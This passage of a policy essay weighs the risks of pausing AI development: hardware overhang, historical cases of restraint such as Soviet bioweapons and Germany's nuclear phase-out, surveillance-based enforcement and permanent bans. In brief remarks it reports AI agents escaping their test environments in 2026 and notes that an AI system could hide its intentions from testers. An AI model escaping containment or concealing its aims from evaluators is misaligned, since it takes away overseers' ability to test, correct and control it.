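The last column shows how valuable a month of safety work on late systems must be, compared with a month on earlier ones, before the pause does more harm than good. In the last row, which is the case opponents of a pause have in mind, catch-up is complete just as AI becomes dangerous. The pause then adds no time and only replaces nine months of work on late systems with nine months on weaker ones. In the second row, the jump is over long before AI becomes dangerous, so researchers get the extra 25 months and lose nothing.

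In one case of Gan's model of pauses, described earlier, the productivity of safety research triples as systems improve. If a late month of safety research were worth three earlier ones, the pause would be harmful in both rows with complete catch-up and helpful in both with partial catch-up. Gan's results did not include catch-up, because development in his model resumes at its old pace. The example leaves out background risk, which would count against the pause, and the time governments and the public would gain to prepare, which would count for it.

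Complete catch-up within a year seems unlikely after a three-year pause, because algorithmic research would have to continue at full speed without large training runs, and budgets would have to rise about 57-fold almost at once. Partial catch-up is more likely. In that case, overhang makes a pause less useful but not counterproductive, unless late systems are several times more valuable for research. Complete catch-up is more plausible after a shorter pause because budgets need to rise much less, but there is also less of a backlog to release.

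How much time a jump would take away also depends on how fast takeoff would be without a pause. If AI would normally take about two years to get from roughly human level to far beyond it, developers would lose valuable time only if they could use up the backlog in far less time than that. If takeoff would last only a few months anyway, there would be little time with late systems to lose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, address this in the If Anyone Builds It piece *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady growth in inputs would not guarantee a gradual takeoff. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might soon find algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of faster AIs run on the same hardware. If training needs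 much more computing power than running the finished model, a hardware overhang appears whenever a training run ends, with or without a pause.

They also doubt that a steady supply of stronger models would teach researchers how to make AI safe. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and they think nobody is close to knowing how to give such systems the goals developers intend. If they are right, late systems have little extra value for research, and the time a pause adds is the deciding consideration. Belrose takes nearly the opposite view, that safety research made little progress until researchers had capable models to study. The disagreement about overhang is therefore largely about how people learn to align AI, and knowing the size of the jump would not resolve it.

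Yudkowsky and Soares add that OpenAI's Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then hurried to build far more computing hardware. That is a good reason to doubt that concern about overhang guided OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Lifting a pause gradually could avoid much of the danger. If regulators let the permitted size of training runs rise at the old rate of fivefold a year, and lowered the starting point to offset better algorithms, developers would pass through the stages they had missed at about the normal pace. This resembles the repeated checks that Carlsmith favours. He lists overhangs among the ways restraint can do harm, particularly to a society that has not adapted to the accumulated progress.

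A pause can end gradually only if regulators stay in control throughout, and they may not. Belrose argues, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that countries outside the pause would limit how long it could last. As they caught up, the pressure to lift it quickly would grow, and a gradual exit would become harder. A court ruling, a change of government or a loophole could also end it suddenly. The risk of abrupt progress is especially high if the pause rests on an order that the next president is expected to cancel, because companies then have a strong incentive to stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the day it ends.

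## Historical cases of restraint and what followed

AI companies have not yet paused long enough to show the lasting effects of a pause, but governments and scientists have held back other technologies for months or decades, and historians can trace what happened next. Some of these cases support the warnings about overcaution, and others count against them.

### A treaty that one side broke

The best-known example of a rival exploiting restraint began on 25 November 1969, when the United States announced that it was giving up biological weapons. It destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. But the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons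 Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

By one account, the Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities under three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. One review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the programme employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992. Western governments did not learn its full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

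No catastrophe followed, partly because there was no major war in which the Soviet Union might have used its biological weapons. Its bombers could have carried them to Europe or China but not to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The United States had also kept its nuclear weapons, so giving up biological ones hardly weakened its ability to retaliate.

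Luck may have helped too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed scores of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most of the victims lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but plague can, and the Soviet programme also weaponised it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, describes an accident in the 1930s in which a researcher unknowingly caught plague and travelled to Moscow. He infected two other people and all three died, but health officials stopped the disease from spreading further.

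American restraint probably did not cause the Soviet expansion. The Soviet programme was already about 40 years old when the United States gave up its own. Zilinskas attributes the expansion partly to Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West and stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to bring it to their country. American intelligence may also have contributed to the expansion. Until mid-1971 it used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme.

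Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials and scientists that this deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. But *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that he and Zilinskas thought Soviet officials had apparently increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. If so, the Soviet Union carried out part of its expansion because it did not believe the United States had disarmed, and the United States took the risk of disarming without the full benefit of being trusted.

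Inspections could have reduced both problems. Britain's draft of the treaty included them, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them. An AI pause without inspections would allow the same kind of cheating, although large training runs may be harder to hide than germ factories. Biopreparat could pass as a pharmaceutical business, but advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from what Carlsmith calls "a very specific supply chain".

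### A rival that had already given up

The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the West later underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for years.

Their fear was reasonable at first. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and NIST, the American standards agency, says Germany started with a two-year lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, recalled that without firm evidence otherwise, he had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. Any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous", he said in a passage that the Nuclear Museum quotes.

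Germany scrapped its nuclear weapons programme in July 1942, according to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*. Its researchers knew that separating the necessary isotopes would take at least five years. They continued smaller-scale research, and in April 1945 American investigators found their last experimental reactor, which had come close to a self-sustaining reaction but never achieved one.

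The investigators belonged to the Alsos Mission, an intelligence unit the United States set up in 1943 to find out how far Germany had got. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by November 1944 the unit's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Manhattan Project had therefore spent more than two years racing a competitor that had dropped out. OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* says the project's leaders firmly believed they were in a race for most of the war. The project continued after the discovery. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 because its original purpose had gone, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

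Groves's assumption was defensible, since a German bomb would have been a disaster and he had little evidence against one. The same assumption is much harder to defend when racing is itself dangerous. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country does better to hold back if its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. A government that assumes the worst until proven otherwise treats that probability as zero, so it will race even against a rival that has stopped.

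Estimates of secret programmes can therefore be badly wrong in either direction. Claims about Chinese AI are better supported, because outsiders can test Chinese models as soon as companies release them. But those tests don't show what a government might be building in secret, which other countries would most need to know during an agreed pause.

### Deaths from a nuclear phase-out

Restraint can also cause deaths when no rival is involved. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and two more by the end of 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated that the resulting air pollution caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year.

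The researchers trained a machine learning model on data about the German electricity system from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather and fuel prices. The model predicted each power plant's hourly output with and without the nuclear closures. On average, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours more than it otherwise would have, imports about 10 more and gas about 8 more. The researchers then used each plant's emissions and earlier studies of pollution's health effects to estimate the number of deaths.

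A second method, based on air quality measured near the plants, put the annual cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. It counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5% of the population, so it probably missed some deaths. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), puts the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, down from $12 billion in the working paper. In both versions, deaths account for most of the cost, and the total is well above the likely savings from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste.

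Germany's new wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. Defenders of the phase-out can point out that Germany burned about as much coal for electricity in 2017 as in 2010 while its renewable capacity more than doubled, which suggests that renewables replaced the reactors. A better objection is that Germany might have built less renewable power without the phase-out. It raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity after the decision. To test this objection, the researchers assumed that renewables would otherwise have produced 30 terawatt-hours less by 2017. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after allowing for the extra renewables, and that the effect lasted until at least 2019.

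Two other estimates of the total number of deaths are 5,800, from the preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, and 19,200, from the campaign group WePlanet.

| Estimate | Extra carbon dioxide, million tonnes | Extra deaths | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, each year | 36 | 1,100 | 30 |
| *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, in total | 230 | 5,800 | 25 |
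| WePlanet, in total | 730 | 19,200 | 26 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the disagreement is mainly about how much extra fossil fuel Germany burned. WePlanet has the highest figure because it assumes that coal replaced almost all the lost nuclear power.

Even 1,100 deaths a year is only about one in 800 deaths in Germany. A country can bear such a loss indefinitely, so the case is no evidence that overcaution leads to existential catastrophe. But it casts doubt on the idea that people will notice and correct overcaution. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power plant. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Even if a government repeals a phase-out within a few months, it can't quickly restart dismantled reactors.

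### A pause that ended as planned

In July 1974, eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or carry genes linked to cancer. Researchers seem to have complied.

The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and not to do a few experiments at all. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years as the work proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by altered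 bacteria.

The moratorium lasted about seven months and did not become a permanent ban. It covered a short list of experiments, and the letter that proposed it also called for the meeting that ended it. Scientists who broke it risked their reputations and funding, while those who kept to it gave up little money. An AI company that stopped training new models for seven months would give up much more money.

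By Zilinskas's account, the Soviet Union, a rival that did not share the scientists' aims, decided in the early 1970s to use genetic engineering for weapons. But Soviet biology was so far behind that a seven-month pause can hardly have mattered, and according to Leitenberg the Soviet stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains in 1990. A short pause by a clear leader is less dangerous than one by a developer only a few weeks ahead.

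James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. He later regretted the moratorium because the feared harms never appeared. Their absence doesn't by itself show that the moratorium was overcautious. Biologists in 1974 could not rule out the escape of a dangerous organism, and seven months was a modest delay for agreeing on how to prevent one.

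### How a false alarm can weaken later restraint

Restraint that later looks needless can cause harm later if it makes people less willing to accept restraint when they need it. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can backfire, and Carlsmith worries that badly calibrated restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. If developers ignored a sound warning because of an earlier false alarm, the earlier overcaution would be partly responsible for their lack of caution.

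A false alarm damages experts' credibility more when their warning was more confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public thinks a group of experts is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist, and that an alarmist group's warnings come true one time in a hundred. If a reliable group's warnings come true one time in five, one false alarm lowers the public's confidence that the group is reliable from 50% to 45%, and five in a row lower it to 26%. If a reliable group's warnings come true nine times in ten, one false alarm lowers it to 9%. Experts who warn of a small chance of disaster can therefore raise several false alarms and keep some trust, if people remember the odds they gave.

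An early pause may be worthwhile even if it makes a later one less likely. Suppose a later pause would cut the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and an early one lowers the chance that governments will adopt the later one from 40% to 30%. That lower chance raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, so the early pause is worthwhile if its other effects reduce the probability by more than that.

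The American swine flu programme of 1976 is the standard example of caution that lost its credibility. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests suggested that more than 200 others had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October, but the pandemic never came. About 45 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. By then doctors had noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among the vaccinated. Later studies found roughly one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 450 in all.

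Officials had good reason to make a vaccine quickly but less reason to start vaccinating people when the virus had not spread beyond the base. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, supported the programme at first but later urged officials to store the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for AI. He particularly wants societies to be able to restrain AI if the evidence of danger grows stronger, which he calls "building the brakes". A false alarm should do less damage if people have only prepared.

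The programme embarrassed the government, and the director of the Center for Disease Control lost his job over it. Its effect on later caution is less clear. When a different swine flu virus caused a real pandemic in 2009, the United States vaccinated about 27% of the population in another mass campaign, compared with about a fifth in 1976. This suggests that trust had not collapsed, but the comparison is hard to interpret. The virus was spreading widely in 2009, which should have raised demand, and most of the vaccine arrived late, which would have reduced it.

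Biologists paused research again after Asilomar, even though the dangers discussed there had turned out to be smaller than feared. In January 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily suspended experiments that made bird flu easier to transmit between mammals, and resumed them a year later. The US government stopped funding some similar research from 2014 to 2017.

AI has also had false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students published a replica of the full model, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who distrust warnings about AI still bring up the episode.

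The GPT-2 episode did not make companies more willing to release their models. OpenAI kept the parameters of its next major model, GPT-3, private, and in 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months. Keeping a model private also protects a company's revenue, so the practice is weak evidence of whether people still believed the warnings. GPT-2 does show that a developer can drop a restriction after nine months and later impose much stricter ones.

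In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped. A pause would have changed little at OpenAI, at least, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. The letter had not predicted a disaster within six months, so the absence of one did little to show that it was a false alarm, though it gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the letter.

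Official concern grew in the months after the letter. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Political support for safety rules later faded in the United States, but the change of government in 2025 is a simpler explanation than disappointment with the letter. In 2026, several companies held back some of their work. OpenAI did so after its agents escaped their test environments. So far, direct evidence of danger seems to have influenced developers more than their memories of earlier warnings.

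None of this rules out a stronger backlash later. The delayed release of GPT-2 inconvenienced hardly anyone, and the 2023 letter did the companies no harm. If a three-year halt put thousands of people out of work and turned out to be unnecessary, the public would have a much better reason to refuse another.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

People remember these cases because something striking happened. Historians rarely write about restraint that worked quietly or did a little harm that nobody measured. The German deaths show that restraint can lead to harm, but counting such cases cannot show how often it does.

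There are also very few historical cases of restraint, and the record could not include one that ended in human extinction, because nobody would have been left to record it. Even if someone picked ten episodes at random and found that none had ended in existential catastrophe, that would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a catastrophe rate of one in four. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower have to come from outside this record.

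None of the restrained technologies could have taken control away from humanity by itself. A pathogen can kill enormous numbers of people, but it doesn't plan or resist attempts to contain it. That difference strengthens the case for restraint, because being wrong about a superintelligence could be much worse than being wrong about a reactor.

Losing a lead may also be more dangerous with AI. The Soviet Union led the United States in biological weapons for almost two decades and gained no lasting advantage. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and having germ weapons didn't help Soviet scientists build better ones. AI might speed up its own development, and the first country to build superintelligence might be able to disarm the others. Restraint that was safe with germ weapons could therefore be dangerous with AI if a rival cheated for even a fraction of those two decades.

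## Scenarios of oppressive enforcement and permanent renunciation

Preventing rivals from cheating on an AI pause requires strong enforcement, which creates other dangers. The organisation that polices AI might become the instrument of a lasting dictatorship, or it might permanently prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Either could happen without anyone launching a dangerous AI system. No government has yet enforced a halt to AI development, so the evidence for both outcomes consists of scenarios and a few loose historical parallels. Scenarios can show which policies make an outcome more likely, but they are little help in estimating its probability.

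### From tracking chips to questioning researchers

One of the most detailed enforcement plans is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them, so governments could track new ones. They could also send police and intelligence agencies to find existing chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

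The next step is to monitor what the chips do. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. At 40% of top speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, so this part of the regime could exempt small users.

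Policing research is much more intrusive than controlling hardware. But better algorithms gradually undermine limits on computing power, so *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Carlsmith is more optimistic about controlling hardware alone. He thinks a large coalition that tightened its limits over time could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody would deploy AI capable of ending the world.

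*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could police research. About half of the innovations in an earlier study of two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, half the number the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors would also have to watch people. His 28 possible measures include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers and official review of papers before publication. Offenders might go to prison. He roughly guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its previous level.

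Being highly confident that no illicit project exists would require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "much scarier" than chip controls. But many of Scher's measures have harmless precedents. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every U.S. nuclear power plant since 1978, and chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher also suggests safeguards, such as search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so monitoring them would cover far fewer people than monitoring the whole population.

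That difference could shrink as a halt goes on. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that developers may eventually be able to train human-level AI with only 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years. At that rate, those operations would cost about $60,000 after ten years and $4,000 after twenty, and enforcers would have to worry about ordinary households. Barnett concludes, with some hesitation, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. As an illustration, he uses a scene from Bostrom's earlier work in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones.

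If AI systems did most of the research, interviewing human researchers would achieve much less, and enforcers would have to monitor the AI systems as well. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, but small models that run on consumer hardware would be much harder to find than human researchers.

### Why approval tends to merge with control

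Surveillance leads to lasting tyranny only if someone can use it for other purposes and keep control of it. Domestic regulation offers some protection against that, because the regulator doesn't have to own what it regulates. As Carlsmith points out, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration doesn't make drugs. An AI regulator could likewise examine a company's evidence of safety and decide whether the company may proceed, while several companies continued to compete.

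This is much harder between rival countries. Evidence that a new system is safe may include the developer's most valuable secrets. American officials would expect any Chinese staff at an international agency to pass those secrets home, and the agency might also employ people who secretly worked for China. Leaked methods could then speed up hidden projects and shorten the time that the pause gains. Carlsmith sees no neutral third party that both sides would trust, which leaves governments with three main choices:

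- They can share their secrets, which pushes them towards a single joint project.
- One country or alliance can become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else while it approves its own systems.
- They can approve nothing.

Under either of the first two, whoever can forbid others to build advanced AI also controls the most advanced AI. The third avoids this, but it makes permanent renunciation more likely. Carlsmith mentions that AI-assisted verification might avoid this tradeoff. An automated reviewer could report whether a project met the rules without revealing how its AI worked. Scher proposes something similar for finding banned research in a company's code, but warns that inspectors would have to make sure the right check ran every time and nobody could trick the reviewer.

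The draft treaty would give the United States and China the first seats on its governing council. Each could restrain the other, but at first no other country would have a vote. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it carries less of that risk than the current course.

Enforcement might lower the risk of dictatorship overall, because unrestrained development can also concentrate power: one company or government may gain a decisive advantage. Carlsmith argues that restraint could give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Even governments that don't worry about misalignment might agree to restraint to stop any one country from seeking military supremacy. He considers the net effect of restraint on concentration of power unclear.

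An enforcer that obeyed its own ban would also lack superintelligence, the technology most likely to make a dictatorship permanent. Matthew Barnett cites East Germany as evidence that a regime can have lasting effects, since its former citizens still vote differently from other Germans. But its government fell in 1989 after 40 years, even though East Germany was among the most closely watched societies in history. An enforcer that secretly or openly exempted itself from the ban would be much more dangerous.

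In the constructed example from the timing models, with a transition risk of 10% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait raised the chance of survival by nearly seven percentage points. If a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, an added 7% chance that enforcement produces one would cancel that gain. With a transition risk of 50%, the added chance would have to be nearly 48%. At the 10% transition risk, a one-year pause gains so little that an added chance of 1% would cancel it, although such a short pause could probably rely on chip controls alone.

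### Military exemptions and accusations of cheating

Governments often exempt their own security services from the rules they impose on a technology. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a moratorium had the same gap, researchers, chips and money would probably move from companies to defence ministries. Bostrom expects this shift to bring more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. A small group of officials might then control the only advanced AI in the country, which would make it easier for leaders already in office to seize more power. The risk of misalignment would also remain, because a military superintelligence could be misaligned too.

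Military secrecy also creates suspicion between countries. *The Closing Window* notes that a state may keep inspectors out of its military data centres and classified programmes whether or not it has anything to hide, so an honest government can appear to be cheating. For example, if a rival ran a secret programme in one year out of 20, and intelligence agencies detected it 80% of the time but also raised a false alarm in 10% of the honest years, only about 30% of their alarms would be correct.

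Britain helped to invade Iraq over suspected weapons stockpiles that nobody found, and then reviewed its weapons intelligence in 2004. Scher cites that review when suggesting that agencies could look for hidden AI projects much as they once looked for hidden weapons programmes. Scher thinks AI research would be even harder to detect, because its only conspicuous physical traces are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

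The draft treaty relies first on sanctions and visa bans, but it also allows members to disrupt a dangerous project. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose predicts that countries observing a pause would be tempted to attack countries that don't. She quotes Yudkowsky's advice to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Carlsmith thinks even a cooperative agreement may need the threat of attack to back it up, and that members might deliberately build data centres where others could easily strike them. This might deter cheating, but a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war between great powers.

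Matthew Barnett compares such proposals to Bertrand Russell's position between 1945 and 1948. Russell, a pacifist in the First World War, came to believe that only a world government could prevent nuclear annihilation. He therefore wanted to threaten Moscow with a nuclear attack unless it accepted such a government. He later changed his mind, and the annihilation he feared has not happened. His case shows how fear of one catastrophe can lead a thoughtful person to risk another, though it doesn't prove that today's warnings are wrong.

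A limited agreement gives less cause for conflict. Bostrom describes one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle. It is easier to verify that data centres are idle than that no one is doing research, and a party that cheated could gain only a small advantage in a few months.

### Whether renunciation would be an existential catastrophe

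Permanently renouncing superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe if only superintelligence could end disease, protect civilisation from other threats and let it spread beyond the solar system. Civilisation would then lose most of what it could have had, even if people lived comfortably on Earth for thousands of years.

Some people reject that premise. Aguirre proposed in 2025 giving up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead, which he hopes can provide many of the same benefits. Carlsmith, who discusses the proposal, expects it to involve larger sacrifices than its supporters hope. Humanity might also reach a similar future more slowly by other means, such as enhancing human intelligence. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that even a delay of thousands of years would then matter little, as long as civilisation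 survived it.

Hardly any leading advocates of a halt want to renounce superintelligence permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically enhanced geniuses prepare for it. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until development is safe, potentially for decades. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be "a serious mistake", but he doubts humanity will have the choice, because any real system of restraint will be too leaky to last forever.

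### How a temporary ban could outlive its purpose

Matthew Barnett thinks a ban could last longer than its supporters intend. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He describes three ways this could happen. Governments might openly pass an indefinite ban. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did in 2011 when a three-month nuclear moratorium became part of a complete phase-out. Or they might set rules so strict that they amount to a ban, much as American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990 even though building plants is legal.

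He also explains why AI restrictions might be unusually hard to lift. If the law required proof of safety, companies might be unable to provide it for decades, because an AI system could hide its intentions from its testers. Governments might also fear a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends, and that fear would grow the longer the pause lasted. Other groups, such as workers worried about their jobs, might want to keep the restrictions for reasons unrelated to safety.

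The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the various bans on human cloning are weaker precedents for an indefinite ban on advanced AI than they look. The treaty's signatories could continue testing underground, and France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Cloning people offers little profit or military power. These bans lasted partly because countries gave up so little by keeping them, whereas a ban on advanced AI would require them to give up a great deal.

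A ban need not be permanent to be disastrous. If it has a constant yearly chance λ of ending, and background risk is h a year, the probability that some other catastrophe comes first is

h / (h + λ).

The table applies this to bans of different average lengths, using Carlsmith's background risk and the lower figure implied by the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Average length of ban | Catastrophe comes first, h = 0.1% | Catastrophe comes first, h = 0.02% |
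|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 0.2% |
| 30 years | 3% | 0.6% |
| 100 years | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 17% |

Most of the danger is in bans that last a century or more. Bostrom suggests one way a delay could last that long without anyone intending it. People often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future. For example, a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may hesitate at the edge, as though a minute's delay were enormously valuable. Those in charge of AI might similarly plan a launch for a later year, decide "not today" when that year arrives, and keep postponing it.

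In his other version, everyone is consistent. The decision-makers are always fairly young and healthy, so they gain from waiting a few decades. By then, younger people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

In Bostrom's timing model, the second version makes the wait long but not endless. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the average person should launch after about nine years. Someone whose yearly chance of dying is 0.2%, roughly that of a 40-year-old in a rich country, should wait about 35 years. Even if such people were always in charge, they would launch once the risk fell to about 1.2%. If safety research stalled before then, under the model they should launch at once. Endless postponement requires something else, such as the swimmer's hesitation or a demand for certainty.

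Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and that the danger is greater when a single dominant country or an international body has broad discretion over timing. Matthew Barnett agrees that the incentive to break a ban would be strong. He observes that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and that a country that developed advanced AI alone could gain far more than a tax haven does. He therefore thinks a ban could last for centuries only under something like a world government, and does not find a permanent ban particularly plausible.

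A permanent ban and a global police state are therefore closely linked risks, so adding their probabilities would count many of the same futures twice. In the comments on his essay, one reader argued that governments would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept totalitarianism, and he replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That shows that oppressive governments are common, but not that rival ones would submit to a shared authority for centuries.

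### Which kinds of restraint carry these dangers

The ratings in this table are relative judgements. They largely follow Bostrom's comparison of three kinds of pause, but the table lists domestic safety standards and short joint pauses separately.

| Restraint | Oppressive enforcement | Militarisation | War over enforcement | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company uses up its lead | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
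| Domestic safety standards | Low | Depends on exemptions | Low | Low |
| National moratorium | Moderate | High with a military exemption | Low, unless it leads to attacks on other countries | Moderate |
| Short joint halt to large training runs | Low | Low if inspectors can enter military sites | Moderate | Low with a fixed end date |
| Open-ended worldwide ban on training and research | High | Low if verification works | High | Highest |

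Bostrom expects a moratorium to be easier to lift if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. One proposal in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarises would pause AI only until governments had set up a monitoring agency.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless renewed. Divided oversight alone can make a permanent ban more likely. If three governments must all agree to lift a ban, any one of them can keep it in place. With a sunset clause, all three must instead agree to renew the ban, so any one of them can let it lapse. Together, the two measures protect against both tyranny and endless delay, but they also let the least cautious government end the ban before the danger has passed.

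## Whether these catastrophes come down to someone else's incautious AI

If one government lets a worldwide ban lapse and a company there launches a misaligned superintelligence, critics might blame the ban for creating an overhang or exhausting the public's patience. Defenders of caution would blame the company. The reduction claim extends their reply to every catastrophe that critics attribute to overcaution:

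1. The catastrophe happens when a developer launches a dangerous AI system.
2. That developer was undercautious.
3. If everyone had been cautious, the catastrophe would not have happened.
4. The fault therefore lies in undercaution, and overcaution still costs only delay.

If this works, it saves the asymmetry claim without requiring an estimate of background risk or a rival's carelessness. But it has to work for every way restraint could lead to catastrophe, and it fails for about half of them.

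| Route | What finally does the damage | Does it come down to incautious AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A less careful rival takes the lead | The rival's misaligned AI | Yes |
| An overhang makes takeoff abrupt | Misaligned AI built with the backlog | Yes, if those who end the pause then rush |
| An early false alarm discredits later warnings | AI launched despite a sound warning | Yes, though the same people may have made both mistakes |
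| AI work moves to the military | Misaligned AI, or a coup using obedient AI | Yes for misalignment, no for a coup |
| An authoritarian state takes the lead | AI that does what its rulers want | No |
| The world waits longer for superintelligence | A pandemic or a nuclear war | No |
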